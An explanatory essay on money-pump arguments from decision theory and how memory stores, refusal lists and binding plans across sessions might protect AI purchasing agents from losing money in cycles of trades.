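# Memory and commitments across sessions as protection against money pumps for AI agents

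## What a money pump is and what memory could do about it

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is willing to make, that leaves the agent with what it had at the start but less money. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s about what the possibility of a money pump proves, and many think it proves that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The practical risk of losing money matters more now that people use AI agents to buy and negotiate, because some of these agents start every conversation with no record of the last one. The question is whether remembering past trades, or keeping past commitments, would protect such an agent.

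In the classic example, as told in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a professor in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean has heard that she would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (contract C), because it pays so much better, and hints that he could arrange it. She slips him $20 and gets C. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) to C, because it brings more prestige for only a little less money, so she pays another $20 for B. She prefers A to B for the same reason, so she pays a third $20 and has contract A again, $60 poorer.

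One lap costs her $60 in fees. Her pay rose by $1,000 and then fell by $500 twice, and she dropped two ranks and climbed back one at a time, so she ends with the pay and rank she started with. The dean then offers her contract C again. If her preferences don't change, ten laps will take thirty trades and cost her $600, which is 12 percent of the salary in contract A. During the eighty-fourth lap, her total fees will exceed the whole $5,000.

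Her trouble is that her preferences are cyclic. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whatever she holds, there is a contract on the desk that she likes better. A preference, for Gustafsson, is a disposition to rank one thing above another if one were to compare them. (With software, people often settle for something thinner, and count an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably picks X over Y.)

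An agent can easily end up with cyclic preferences by following a rule that seems reasonable. Gustafsson mentions the rule of comparing options on three criteria and preferring whichever wins on at least two. Suppose a purchasing agent applies this rule to three suppliers. Supplier A is the cheapest, the slowest and middling in quality. B is the fastest, middling on price and the worst in quality. C has the best quality, middling speed and the highest price. Then A beats B on price and quality, B beats C on price and speed, and C beats A on speed and quality, so the agent's preferences form a cycle like the professor's.

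In the end, the dean sells contract A back, leaving the agent with A minus $60. Gustafsson calls this outcome, A-minus, a souring of A, meaning the same option but certainly worse in some respect that the agent cares about. His formal version of the pump is simpler than the story, since the swaps from A to C and from C to B are free and only the last step, from B to A-minus, costs anything. It works as long as the fee is small enough that the agent still prefers A-minus to B. Gustafsson assumes such a fee exists because anyone who really prefers A to B prefers it by some margin and would give up something, perhaps a cent, to get it. Without that assumption, an agent could escape the pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

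A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, after which it has paid for something it could have kept for free. Paying $20 to swap one job for a better one is an ordinary purchase, but an agent that pays $60 over a series of swaps and ends up with its original job has been money pumped.

A money-pump argument concludes from the mere possibility of such a series that the preferences behind it are irrational, so it does not matter whether the series ever happens. Gustafsson does not claim that the set-ups are likely. He is also not bothered by experiments showing that real people do not let anyone pump them for long, because he thinks someone who changes her preferences to stop the losses has learned the argument's lesson. But a person can be open to a sure loss without ever losing money, and whoever owns the money cares mostly about actual losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia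 of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes a similar point about a related argument, in which a bookmaker exploits someone's inconsistent betting odds. The person may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can always refuse to bet.

### Knowing the offers in advance

The professor does not know which offers are coming. Gustafsson thinks this makes the simple story a weak argument, since losing to someone who knows more than you need not mean that anything is wrong with your preferences. In a proper money-pump argument, the agent therefore knows beforehand every offer, in order, and what follows from each answer. She can then look ahead and see that some of the trades are against her interest, so the simple circle of trades no longer exploits her. Gustafsson builds other sequences of offers that exploit even an agent who looks ahead.

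The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees with Gustafsson about a good deal, but he makes the same distinction in his online post *There are no coherence theorems*. If an agent does not know which trades are coming, or cannot reason backwards from them, its loss may come from ignorance or poor reasoning rather than a defect in its preferences.

An AI agent in a marketplace usually doesn't know what sequence of offers it will face. It sees one offer, and the next may come from anybody. Its records may therefore be its only evidence that the offers form a sequence. If the agent already knew the full sequence, its records would add no information and could help only by giving it a reason or a commitment that it would otherwise lack.

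### A good memory that gives no reason

The professor in the story remembers everything, and the dean even tells her that he is reoffering the full professorship, but she still pays.

This rests on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. The offers form a tree in which each choice is a node, with one branch for accepting and one for declining. Under the principle, what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on the parts of the tree still reachable from it. At the third offer she has B and can keep it or pay for A. She once had A for nothing, but that was on a branch she has already left, and Gustafsson regards the lost chance as a sunk cost. She prefers A minus the fee to B, so she pays.

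Some readers take this to mean that the agent has no memory. One reader of the book's case against cyclic preferences asked why anyone should assume that, and suggested that the agent could survey the whole tree, pick an ending in which nobody has pumped it, and stick to the plan for getting there. Sticking to the plan takes a willingness to turn down a trade that the agent prefers at that moment, which philosophers call resolute choice, and better recall would not supply that willingness.

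In a discussion under Thornley's post, Gustafsson clarified that his objection holds even if agents have good enough memories, because the earlier availability of A gives an agent no reason to refuse A-minus at the later node. Thornley was willing to grant this as a claim about rationality. But he denied that it tells us much about what advanced artificial agents will do, since someone could build an agent whose choices depend on what it turned down before.

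An agent with no records is easy to confuse with one that has perfect records but obeys Separability, because both pay at the third offer. They need different repairs, though. Keeping records may stop the forgetful agent from paying, but the agent that obeys Separability will still pay after reading its records and agreeing that they are accurate.

Separability still allows an agent to use the past in one way, as evidence about the future. If the dean has taken the professor through the cycle once, that is some evidence that he will try it again, and a second cycle lies on branches she can still reach. If she expects to end up back at A with another $60 gone, she has a forward-looking reason to stay put or to stop partway through. So even an agent that strictly follows Separability can benefit from memory, as long as it did not know the whole decision tree from the start.

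### How a language-model agent remembers

Unlike the professor, who cannot help remembering what she traded ten minutes ago, a language model keeps no record of its dealings from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a stateless function that takes in text and returns a probability distribution over continuations. In each call, the model has only its context window to go on, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The guide's example is a window of 128,000 tokens, or roughly half a million characters at about four characters per token.

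An agent's apparent memory comes from software around the model that feeds text back into it. The agent runs the model in a loop. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a scheme in which each turn of the loop fetches stored material, plans, acts, and records what happened. A session is a single conversation thread, such as one chat window. Short-term memory is a sliding window over the recent turns of the current session. Long-term memory is a database that persists between sessions, which the agent searches as needed. "Memory store" is a plainer name for that database, or for any other records kept outside the model and brought back in later sessions.

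An agent loses its working context when the session ends or the process crashes, unless something has saved it elsewhere. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes partial plans among the losses. A longer context window gives the agent more room to work in, but according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it does not provide storage across sessions or a way to pick out the right item from months of history. Some agents have no store at all. *Memory as Asset* (2026) puts the early frameworks ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI largely in this group, because they depend on the current prompt and a limited window and cannot carry what they learn from one task to the next.

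Suppose the dean offers these trades to a purchasing agent. If all three happen in one session, the agent has them in its context until the first one drops out of the context window. But suppose each trade happens in a separate session and the agent has no memory store. On Monday it swaps A for C. On Tuesday it finds C in the inventory and accepts an attractive offer to trade it for B. On Wednesday it finds B and pays $20 to trade it for A. Each trade is good by the agent's own standards, but the account is now down $60, and checking the balance would show the agent the loss without explaining it.

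With a memory store, the result depends on what the agent wrote down and what it reads back. Reading everything back takes a lot of compute, so memory systems like those *Agent Memory* (2026) describes keep the full state outside the model and return only what is relevant to the current query. When the dean offers C again on Thursday, the search may return Monday's swap of A for C, which would be a strong hint of a money pump. Or it may return only a note that the agent prefers C to A, which is correct but makes the agent more likely to pay.

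### Three jobs for memory

People who say that memory protects an agent from money pumps can mean quite different things by it.

The modest claim is that memory would let the agent notice a cycle while it was under way. For this it needs a record of what it has held and paid, going back at least one full cycle. Even then, it would notice late. In the professor's case, the earliest sign is the third offer, when she is offered A again, and by then she is $40 down. The record also does not stop the cycle by itself. The agent still has to refuse the trade, revise its preferences, or ask its principal, the person or firm whose money it is spending.

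An agent could also use its memory to rule out options because of what it gave up earlier. If it remembers that it once had A for free, it refuses A-minus, however well A-minus compares with B. It has to store a list of the options it gave up, but not a history of payments. Thornley defends a rule of this kind, though for agents whose preferences have gaps rather than cycles. Such a rule directly conflicts with Separability, and it can make an agent turn down a trade it would prefer. If the professor applies it at the third offer, she keeps B and has $40 less than she started with, even though she could get back her original contract, which she still prefers to B, for another $20.

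Memory can also help an agent keep a promise or a plan. If the agent decided earlier, or told somebody, that it would not trade away contract A, later sessions hold to that. The store has to contain the commitment, and the later session has to treat it as binding, not just as a record of what an earlier session thought. Gustafsson would say that having once adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. A promise to another party may provide a stronger reason, because breaking it can have future consequences. Only this use of memory can stop the first trade, before there is any pattern to notice and before the agent has given anything up. It also looks like the easiest to abuse, since an agent that honours whatever promises it finds in its memory store will honour a forged one too.

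The cases below test these jobs one by one, and they differ in how much the agent knows. When the agent knows the whole decision tree in advance, as in the philosophers' examples, noticing the pump doesn't help, and only a reason to refuse or a plan it sticks to can make a difference. When offers arrive unannounced, the agent first has to notice that it is trading in a circle.

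## Three ways to face a money pump that is known in advance

Suppose that, before any trading, the dean gives the professor a list of every offer he will make, in order, and what will follow if she accepts or refuses each one. Decision theorists usually consider three ways for her to proceed. In myopic choice, she treats each offer as though it were the only one. In sophisticated choice, she works out what she would do at the later offers and plans around that. In resolute choice, she adopts a plan and keeps to it even at a point where she would otherwise do something else. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice as better than the other two.

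### The standard pump, with and without foresight

In the standard pump, the dean offers C, then B, then A-minus, and refusing any offer ends the trading. The myopic agent accepts all three offers. The sheet of paper makes no difference to her because she considers only the current offer.

Making a plan is not enough to save her either. Gustafsson describes a naive agent who considers every ending she could reach (A, A-minus, B and C), picks one worth choosing, and heads for it without asking whether she will change course on the way. With cyclic preferences, every ending is worse than some other, so she needs a special rule to choose. Gustafsson's rule strikes out an option only if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. This removes A-minus, because A beats both A-minus and B, the only option A-minus beats. A, B and C survive, so she may decide to head for B, and she accepts two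 swaps to get there. When she then chooses again, only B and A-minus are left. Without A, no remaining option beats A-minus, so she pays to swap B for it. An AI agent that makes a new plan in every session, from whatever options are available that day, could easily make the same mistake.

The sophisticated agent starts from the end of the sheet, a method called backward induction. Offered A-minus for B, she would accept. Accepting B at the middle offer would therefore leave her with A-minus, so she would keep C, even though she prefers B to C. That makes the opening offer a choice between A and C, and she takes C. She makes one swap and stops, with a contract that she likes better than the one she had. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* works through a version with a fee on every swap, as in the dean's story, and the result is the same. The professor would pay $20 for the assistant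 professorship and then walk out.

### Schick's objection and a dean who keeps asking

Foresight seems to answer the whole money pump argument. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected, roughly, that a person who sees what is in store can reject the offer. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," he wrote, in a line that Rabinowicz quotes. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes Schick's point a little differently, saying that someone who has already made two of the trades may see the pattern and refuse any more. Seeing the pattern requires a record of the trades so far, so this version would suit an agent with a memory store that meets the offers unannounced, whereas seeing what is in store requires advance notice of the offers, such as the dean's sheet of paper.

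Levy also quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that refusing to deal with a crooked bookmaker would still leave your opinions contradicting each other. But to avoid losing money, the professor only has to refuse, provided that refusing works.

Rabinowicz found in 1997 that sophisticated choice does not always work. He had argued in print that a sophisticated agent could not be pumped, but then noticed how much his argument depended on the dean giving up after one refusal. Suppose instead that whenever she declines an offer, the dean repeats it at the next stage. There are three stages, and every swap costs $20. At the last stage she will accept whatever he offers, since she prefers it to what she has and no further offers follow. By the same reasoning, she will also accept at the second stage. So if she accepts the first offer she will make three trades and end up with A minus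 $60, and if she declines it she will make two and end up with B minus $40. She prefers A minus $60, so she accepts the first offer and pays $60 in total to end up with the A she started with.

In this set-up, refusing a trade only shortens the series by one, and her preferences always make one more trade look worthwhile. Rabinowicz proves that this holds for any number of stages, as long as the fees never grow large enough to reverse her preferences.

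This reasoning has a weak spot, though. To work out what would happen after a refusal, she has to assume that she would choose sensibly at a point which, by the same reasoning, she could reach only by mistake. Reaching that point would give her some evidence that she does not always choose sensibly. Gustafsson shows that if she expects to make a few errors at such points, declining the opening offer can be the right choice after all.

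### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) remove the weak spot by reversing the order of the offers and ending the trading at the first acceptance instead of the first refusal. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The professor again starts with A and knows the whole schedule.

| Node | If she accepts | If she declines | What a sophisticated agent compares |
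|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has A-minus | She goes on to node 2 | A-minus with B, and takes A-minus |
| 2 | She has B | She goes on to node 3 | B with C, and takes B |
| 3 | She has C | She keeps A | C with A, and takes C |

At node 1 the dean is asking for money in return for nothing. The agent knows that she can have A for free by refusing three times.

She reasons backward. At node 3 she would choose C over A, so declining B at node 2 would get her C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B at node 2. Declining at node 1 would therefore get her B. She prefers A-minus to B, so she pays the dean to keep the contract she already has. The dean has not hidden anything or misled her.

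This version needs much less trust in backward induction. Suppose it were rational to decline at node 1. Then she would reach node 2 without having made a mistake, and still trusting herself. Suppose it were rational to decline there too. Then she would likewise reach node 3 without a mistake and still trusting herself, and she would take C. But by declining at node 2 she would have given up B for the less preferred C, so declining there was not rational. She would therefore take B at node 2, so by declining at node 1 she would have given up A-minus for the less preferred B. Declining at node 1 was therefore not rational either. The argument never depends on how she would behave after an error.

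The fee can also be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the schedule so that each offer costs one cent more than the next, starting with A for $1,000,000.02. If she is always willing to pay one cent more for the contract she prefers, she accepts. The schedule has a little over a hundred million offers, and she only has to answer the first. Nobody with a $5,000 salary has preferences that stay this steady at prices up to a million dollars, but a smaller schedule built the same way might still cost an agent with a company's budget a lot of money.

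### Nothing to remember at node 1

When the professor pays in the Upfront Money Pump, no trade has happened yet, so a log of past trades and a list of the options she has turned down would both be empty. She pays because she correctly predicts that she would take C at the end. She can avoid paying only if something she can count on now will change her later choices.

It turns out that she has to change only one of them. Suppose it is settled that she will refuse C at node 3. Then declining B at node 2 leads to A, which she prefers to B, so she declines B. And declining at node 1 leads to A, which she prefers to A-minus, so she declines there as well. The commitment has to hold against her preferences at a single node, and the other two refusals are just what she wants to do once she can rely on it. (A standing rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down would also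 do the job, because she would have turned down B before C came up. But that rule is itself a commitment about later choices.)

A resolute agent can therefore refuse all three offers and keep A. The only drawback is that, at node 3, it turns down a contract it prefers to the one it holds.

Gustafsson argues that self-regulation, which requires less than a commitment, does not protect an agent from every money pump. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any move that might lead to an ending it would never pick from the complete list. A-minus is such an ending, so the self-regulating professor declines at node 1, then accepts B at node 2 and pays no fee. Gustafsson objects that the proof above still applies to her, since she knows that she will end up with B and prefers A-minus. He also builds a pump for her. Suppose she has a ticket for a fair draw between contracts A, B and C. She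 can pay one small fee now to keep whatever she draws. If she declines, then after the draw the dean will offer her the contract she prefers to the one she drew, for two fees, and she will accept. From the complete list she would pick neither the lottery with one fee nor the lottery with two, since the list includes keeping her ticket for free. Self-regulation therefore cannot rule out either option, and she pays the single fee. A firm decision not to swap after the draw would have saved her that fee as well.

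The philosopher Isaac Levi did not think that paying in this kind of set-up was a fault. Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* reports his argument about the pump with the persistent dean. At the opening offer, the agent cannot choose to refuse everything, because she does not yet control her later choices and can only predict them. She is therefore not passing over a better option, and the fee is more like a tax on having cyclic preferences. Gustafsson agrees that the first payment looks rational given her preferences. He blames the preferences, because they are why she cannot make sure of getting A.

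Rabinowicz argues that money pumps catch only agents who decide piecemeal, one offer at a time, when they could have settled the whole package together. He takes the money-pump arguments to show that agents had better not have cyclic preferences if they want to be able to decide piecemeal. An AI agent that handles each offer in a fresh session decides piecemeal unless something carries a decision from one session to the next.

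### McClennen's case for sticking to a plan

The distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice comes from an article by the economist Robert Strotz, which McClennen discusses in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Strotz was largely concerned with people who overvalue consumption in the near future. Such a person can ignore what she will want later (myopic choice) or predict it and work around it (sophisticated choice). In both cases, she treats her later self's decisions as outside her control. McClennen thinks a rational agent can do better by coordinating with its later selves.

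In Rabinowicz's description, a resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach by some sequence of choices, picks one that is worth choosing from among them, and then makes each move on the way to it. It does not reason backward from what it would be tempted to do.

The later self also needs a reason to follow the plan. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants plans that the agent can defend both when it makes them and when it has to carry them out. He argues that planning saves scarce resources, which the agent values at both times. The Upfront Money Pump fits this argument well. The professor prefers A to A-minus at node 1, and she would prefer it at node 3 too, if she gets there, because she still values money. Her sophisticated twin paid at node 1 and has A-minus. So by the professor's standards at either time, it is better to be resolute.

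McClennen also argues that the agent resists the temptation to deviate because adopting the plan changes how she later values things. Rabinowicz illustrates this with the pump that charges for every swap. Suppose the agent plans to make two trades and stop at B. Before she starts, she prefers A with three fees paid to B with two fees paid. By the time she holds B, her commitment has reversed that preference, so she no longer wants the last trade.

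All of this assumes that some outcome on the full list is worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle benign if the agent can still make a rational choice from all the options together, and vicious if it cannot. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan to stick to. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that there is always a choiceworthy option, but a designer would have to supply one. For instance, the purchasing agent's two-out-of-three rule does not pick a supplier when all three are considered at once, so the designer has to add a tie-breaker, such as staying with the current supplier. This is easy, but the tie-breaker does not follow from the agent's preferences between pairs.

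### Gustafsson's six readings

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice sounds plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all. They are best compared at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent has planned to keep A and the dean is offering C.

On the counter-preferential reading, the agent still prefers C but refuses it. Gustafsson replies that the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so if she prefers C all things considered, it would be irrational to choose A. McClennen's supporters can answer that sticking to the plan has left her with A instead of A-minus. Gustafsson thinks this was a good reason at node 1 but is not one at node 3, because A-minus is no longer among the alternatives and she would get C by breaking the plan.

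The dispute is mostly about what the agent's later self should compare her current position with. McClennen has her compare it with what she would have had if she were not the sort of agent that keeps plans, while Gustafsson has her compare it with what she can get now. Someone who accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what can still be reached bears on the present choice, will side with Gustafsson. But resolute choice amounts to denying that principle, so his objection is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with him. His account of where the loss comes from is consistent, though. Both sides agree that an agent with cyclic preferences who respects Separability will lose money. Gustafsson would give up the cyclic preferences, while the resolute chooser gives up Separability.

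The revision reading is closest to McClennen's view as Rabinowicz reports it. The agent changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, so at node 3 she prefers A to C and has nothing to resist. Gustafsson's first answer is that if she has to change her preferences to escape the pump, there was something wrong with the old ones. This is hardly an objection for a principal whose money is at stake. His second answer is that if adopting a plan can change her preferences, then adopting it is a move and should appear in the decision tree as an extra option at node 1. But adding that option makes it a different decision problem from the one he posed. He can also attach a cost to the option, and if the cost is high enough, she will not take it and the pump works as before.

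But with the extra option in the tree, committing is the better choice whenever it costs less than the dean's fee, since she is comparing A minus the cost of committing with A minus the fee. In the schedule that starts at a million dollars, she should be willing to spend nearly a million on the ability to commit. In practice, a designer pays this cost once, before the agent goes to market, and the dean does not get to set it.

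On the constraint reading, adopting the plan makes the agent unable to deviate. Gustafsson finds this account of ability implausible, since people can break the plans they make. He adds that this is also a different problem with an extra option, much as Odysseus could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or not. Rabinowicz partly disagrees. He accepts that if planning and carrying out the plan were a single decision, it would belong in the tree as a separate move, but he writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot" and faces a new choice at every step, where it could still deviate. That seems right for a person. An AI agent may well be a robot in his sense, since a designer can ensure that no call to the payment system goes through once the agent has set a block. The constraint reading is then literally true, and Gustafsson is correct that the decision problem has changed, as the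 designer intended.

Two further readings treat the agent's resolve as part of her preferences. On the second-order reading, she has ordinary preferences between contracts and a higher-level preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson says that this preference belongs in her overall preferences, which makes the second level unnecessary. This leads to the fine-grained reading, where outcomes include how she reached them. At node 3 she then chooses between A-and-keeping-the-plan and C-and-breaking-it, and she may prefer the former even though she likes C better than A. Gustafsson does not deny that someone could have such preferences, but he thinks they would be irrational, because the plan was meant to avoid a fee that nobody can now charge her.

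Gustafsson says much the same about an agent who simply hates being pumped. At the last offer of the standard pump, where she holds B, she might prefer B to A-minus because A-minus would make her a victim. He calls this honouring a sunk cost.

One could reply that the agent has sunk nothing at node 1 of the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson answers that she can no longer be pumped at nodes 2 and 3, so her dislike of being pumped doesn't affect her choices there, and she would take B at node 2 as before. At node 1 she therefore knows that she won't keep A whatever she does, and should treat it as already lost. This follows if her dislike of being pumped is the only thing that distinguishes her. If she also cares about keeping her plan, she will not take B at node 2, and A is not lost.

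The past can sometimes matter to a choice, even by Gustafsson's standards. He discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than decide herself. The coin comes up for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat because of a toss that is over and could have gone the other way. On Gustafsson's account, the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. By the same reasoning, a promise to another person seems to give a stronger reason to follow through than a private plan does. If the professor has promised her department that she will stay on as full professor, taking C would also break her word, which is a different outcome from just taking C, and it does not seem irrational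 to care about the difference.

On the conservative reading, which is the least demanding, the agent keeps to her plan as long as she does not prefer to abandon it. This does not help at node 3, where she prefers C. It might help an agent with preferential gaps, who has no preference either way, but Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan in that case either.

### Rational to do, or possible to build

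Gustafsson's objections are that resolute choice is irrational, that it rests on an implausible account of human ability, or that it answers a different question from the one he asked. None of them rules out building an agent that refuses C at node 3. The counter-preferential agent, which looks worst from his point of view, is probably the easiest to build, because it could be a short program that checks every purchase against a stored list of refusals.

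The six readings also tend to be hard to tell apart when the agent is software. Gustafsson can ask whether an agent that refuses C still ranks it higher. But if an agent's preferences are only its reliable choices, one that reliably keeps A whenever it has planned to has no hidden preference to override. An observer could equally say that it revised its preferences or that it cares about its plans, and the principal has no reason to mind which.

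Rabinowicz's view falls between McClennen's and Gustafsson's. He thinks resoluteness is a kind of self-control, which people have in varying degrees and usually more of over short periods than long ones. It is good to have, but rationality does not require it. He proposes wise choice, in which the agent considers only the plans it expects it would carry out if it adopted them, and picks the one with the best outcome. The more self-control an agent has, the more plans it can choose from. With none, it is back to sophisticated choice and will pay the dean at node 1.

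This seems the right advice for an AI agent, partly because it turns the philosophical question into something a designer can measure. The designer can put the agent at node 3 a few hundred times, with the plan in its memory store, and count how often it takes C. If it almost never does, a session at node 1 can decline the fee and expect to keep A. If it often does, the plan is not available, even if the session at node 1 writes it down sincerely.

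### What the plan has to look like in storage

*McClennen on Resolute Choice* includes the criticism that McClennen's notion of commitment tacitly assumes simpler abilities, including memory. Remembering a plan is the trivial part of keeping it for a human, but for an agent that starts each session with a blank context, most of the difficulty of keeping a plan lies in these simpler abilities.

Suppose that each node of the Upfront Money Pump falls in a separate session. In the session at node 3, the agent finds A in its inventory and an offer to swap it for C at no charge. The agent prefers C and its balance is untouched, so the swap looks exactly like a good trade, even with a complete log of past purchases. To resist the pump at this node, the agent needs to find an instruction not to swap A for C.

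The instruction has to specify which offers it covers. If it names only the dean, the agent may still accept an offer from his deputy. If it covers every offer of C from anyone, the agent will turn down honest trades it would have been glad to make, perhaps for years. The instruction should therefore also state when it lapses, presumably once the dean's schedule has run out. It has to be worded as a decision that is still in force, because a later session that prefers C might reasonably treat a note like "Planned to keep A" as out of date.

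Whether the store should also hold the reason for the plan depends on which account of resolve the designer relies on. A program that blocks purchases doesn't need the reason, but a language model that reads the plan and then decides for itself does. It is closer to McClennen's picture, in which the later self has to see the case for the plan from its own position, so it needs to read something like "declining all three offers saves the fee that we would otherwise have paid at the start." The reason also helps when circumstances change. If the dean later offers C and an extra $1,000 a year, a session that knows the plan's purpose can tell that this offer was not on the sheet and ask the principal about it.

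If the plan gets lost after node 1, the session at node 2 will accept B. The agent has then paid nothing, but it ranks B below A-minus, so it has done worse than if it had never tried to be resolute. Losing the plan can cost money when the dean is persistent, repeating each refused offer, and charges for every swap. The first session that fails to find the plan pays for C, and if enough offers remain on the schedule, later sessions will pay for the rest of the cycle.

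The plan also has to reach every session that can spend the money, including sessions that run at the same time. Rabinowicz compares an agent without self-control to a married couple who own everything jointly but decide separately what to spend. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences, but a dealer can still trade the wife C for A, then the husband B for C, then the wife A for B, and collect a fee each time. Two sessions that share an account and differ slightly in their instructions or model are in the same position, so a plan that only one of them reads will not protect the account.

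## Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

The professor pays the dean because she prefers each new contract to the one she holds. An agent can also lose money in a circle of trades when it has no preference about some of them. Thornley gives the example of a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may have no preference between them, and she probably still has none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved.

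Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills would choose either pot if it gained an extra bill, unlike someone with a preferential gap. Both people may toss a coin between the original options, so watching them choose doesn't show which attitude they have. The way to test a person or a software agent is to sweeten one option (make it slightly better) and offer the choice again. If they still sometimes take the other option, they have a preferential gap.

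Most people with a preferential gap between an egg and an album would prefer the egg if it came with enough money. Thornley expects this to be common among humans but not a necessary feature of preferential gaps, so an agent could have a gap that remains no matter how much money is added.

Decision theorists often rule out gaps by assuming completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with gaps does not count as maximising expected utility in the standard sense. Gustafsson's money pumps against other departures from expected utility also assume completeness, so much of his project depends on whether agents with gaps can be money-pumped.

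### A pump that permits the loss without forcing it

Suppose an AI agent manages the owner's collection according to her preferences. It holds the egg (A), and a dealer offers the album (B) in exchange. Once the agent has the album, the dealer offers to swap back for a $20 fee. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg with $20 gone (A-minus), so it may accept both offers. It then has the egg it started with and $20 less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

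An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap will accept both offers one time in four. If the dealer keeps making offers, the agent will accept about half of them. A full lap takes two acceptances, so a hundred offers will cost the owner about $500. The losses don't slow the agent down, because each decision concerns at most $20, however much it has already spent.

The agent could have refused either offer without going against any preference, while the professor could escape only by refusing something she preferred. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a pump forcing if the agent's preferences compel it to take the loss, and non-forcing if they merely permit it. He proves that, when no chance is involved, no forcing pump works on an agent whose preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition, proposed by the economist Kotaro Suzumura, allows gaps but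 excludes any circle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the one before and strictly prefers at least one of them. The result holds even for a myopic agent, so an agent with gaps needs neither memory nor foresight to be safe from a forced loss. But it doesn't rule out non-forcing pumps like the one that lost the owner $500, so she still needs an agent that reliably refuses such losses.

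### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that an agent should not choose anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. When the agent swapped the egg for the album, it turned down the egg. Swapping back would leave it with the egg and $20 less, which is strictly worse than the egg, so the agent refuses and keeps the album.

In this example the policy only breaks a tie. Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason backward from its later choices.

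Suppose the agent can take A now, or go on to a later node and choose between B and C. If it preferred A to both, it would see that going on could only make things worse, and it would take A. Now suppose it goes on, and the policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B. It has to take C, which goes against a preference only if it prefers B to C. But then it prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C, so it would have taken A at the start. Thornley says that the proof extends easily to larger trees.

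Gustafsson would still object that the lost egg gives the agent no reason to refuse the last trade. But the agent doesn't need much of a reason to refuse a trade it doesn't prefer, so this policy is easier to defend than a resolute plan that goes against a preference.

### Offers that nobody announced

A commenter on Thornley's post proposed a pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. The agent first chooses between A and C, and sometimes takes C. It then pays a cent to swap C for B, and another cent to swap B for A. It ends up with A, which it could have chosen at the start, and is two cents poorer.

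Thornley answered that an agent that knew about all of these offers would take A, because it would see that taking C leads to A minus two cents. The reader then added a one-cent charge for taking A at the start. The agent would pay it, since losing one cent is better than losing two, and would in effect be paying to have fewer options. Thornley agreed that this looked irrational, although the agent never settles on an option when it could have had one it prefers.

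But he added that he had recently become less convinced that it was reasonable to assume knowledge of the trades when predicting what advanced artificial agents will do. Without that assumption, the reader's pump seems to work. He concluded that there may be a reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences after all, though he mentioned other considerations against this.

This doubt is less serious for the policy than it might seem, at least for an agent that is simply trading. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, the policy never makes it act against a preference, even if every offer comes as a surprise. At the start, it has refused nothing. Suppose that later it prefers none of its refused options to what it holds, and a new offer arrives. If it prefers the new option to its holding, it can accept, because any refused option it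 preferred to the new one would, by transitivity, also be one it preferred to its holding, and there are none. If it does not prefer the new option, it can refuse, which adds nothing to the list that it prefers to its holding. In both cases it still prefers no refused option to what it holds, so the same reasoning covers the next offer.

The policy can fail if the agent can't keep what it has. Suppose the agent takes the album, expecting to keep it, but the dealer turns out to have a right to reclaim it, leaving the agent with the egg and either $20 or $30 less. Both outcomes are worse than the egg alone, so the policy rules out every option the agent has left. A purchasing agent could easily face this problem when a contract expires or a supplier cancels an order.

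### What the agent has to remember

Suppose the agent has no memory store and swaps the egg for the album on Monday. On Tuesday, a new session finds the album in the inventory and an offer to trade it and $20 for the egg. According to the owner's instructions, she has no preference between keeping the album and making this trade. The session has no record of the agent turning anything down, so the policy allows the trade. The agent tosses a coin, and half of the time it gets heads and pays. It has then followed the policy on both days and still ended up with A-minus.

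The agent therefore needs a list of the options it has turned down, both the offers it refused and the things it gave up in trades. It doesn't need to know who made the offers, when, or in what order.

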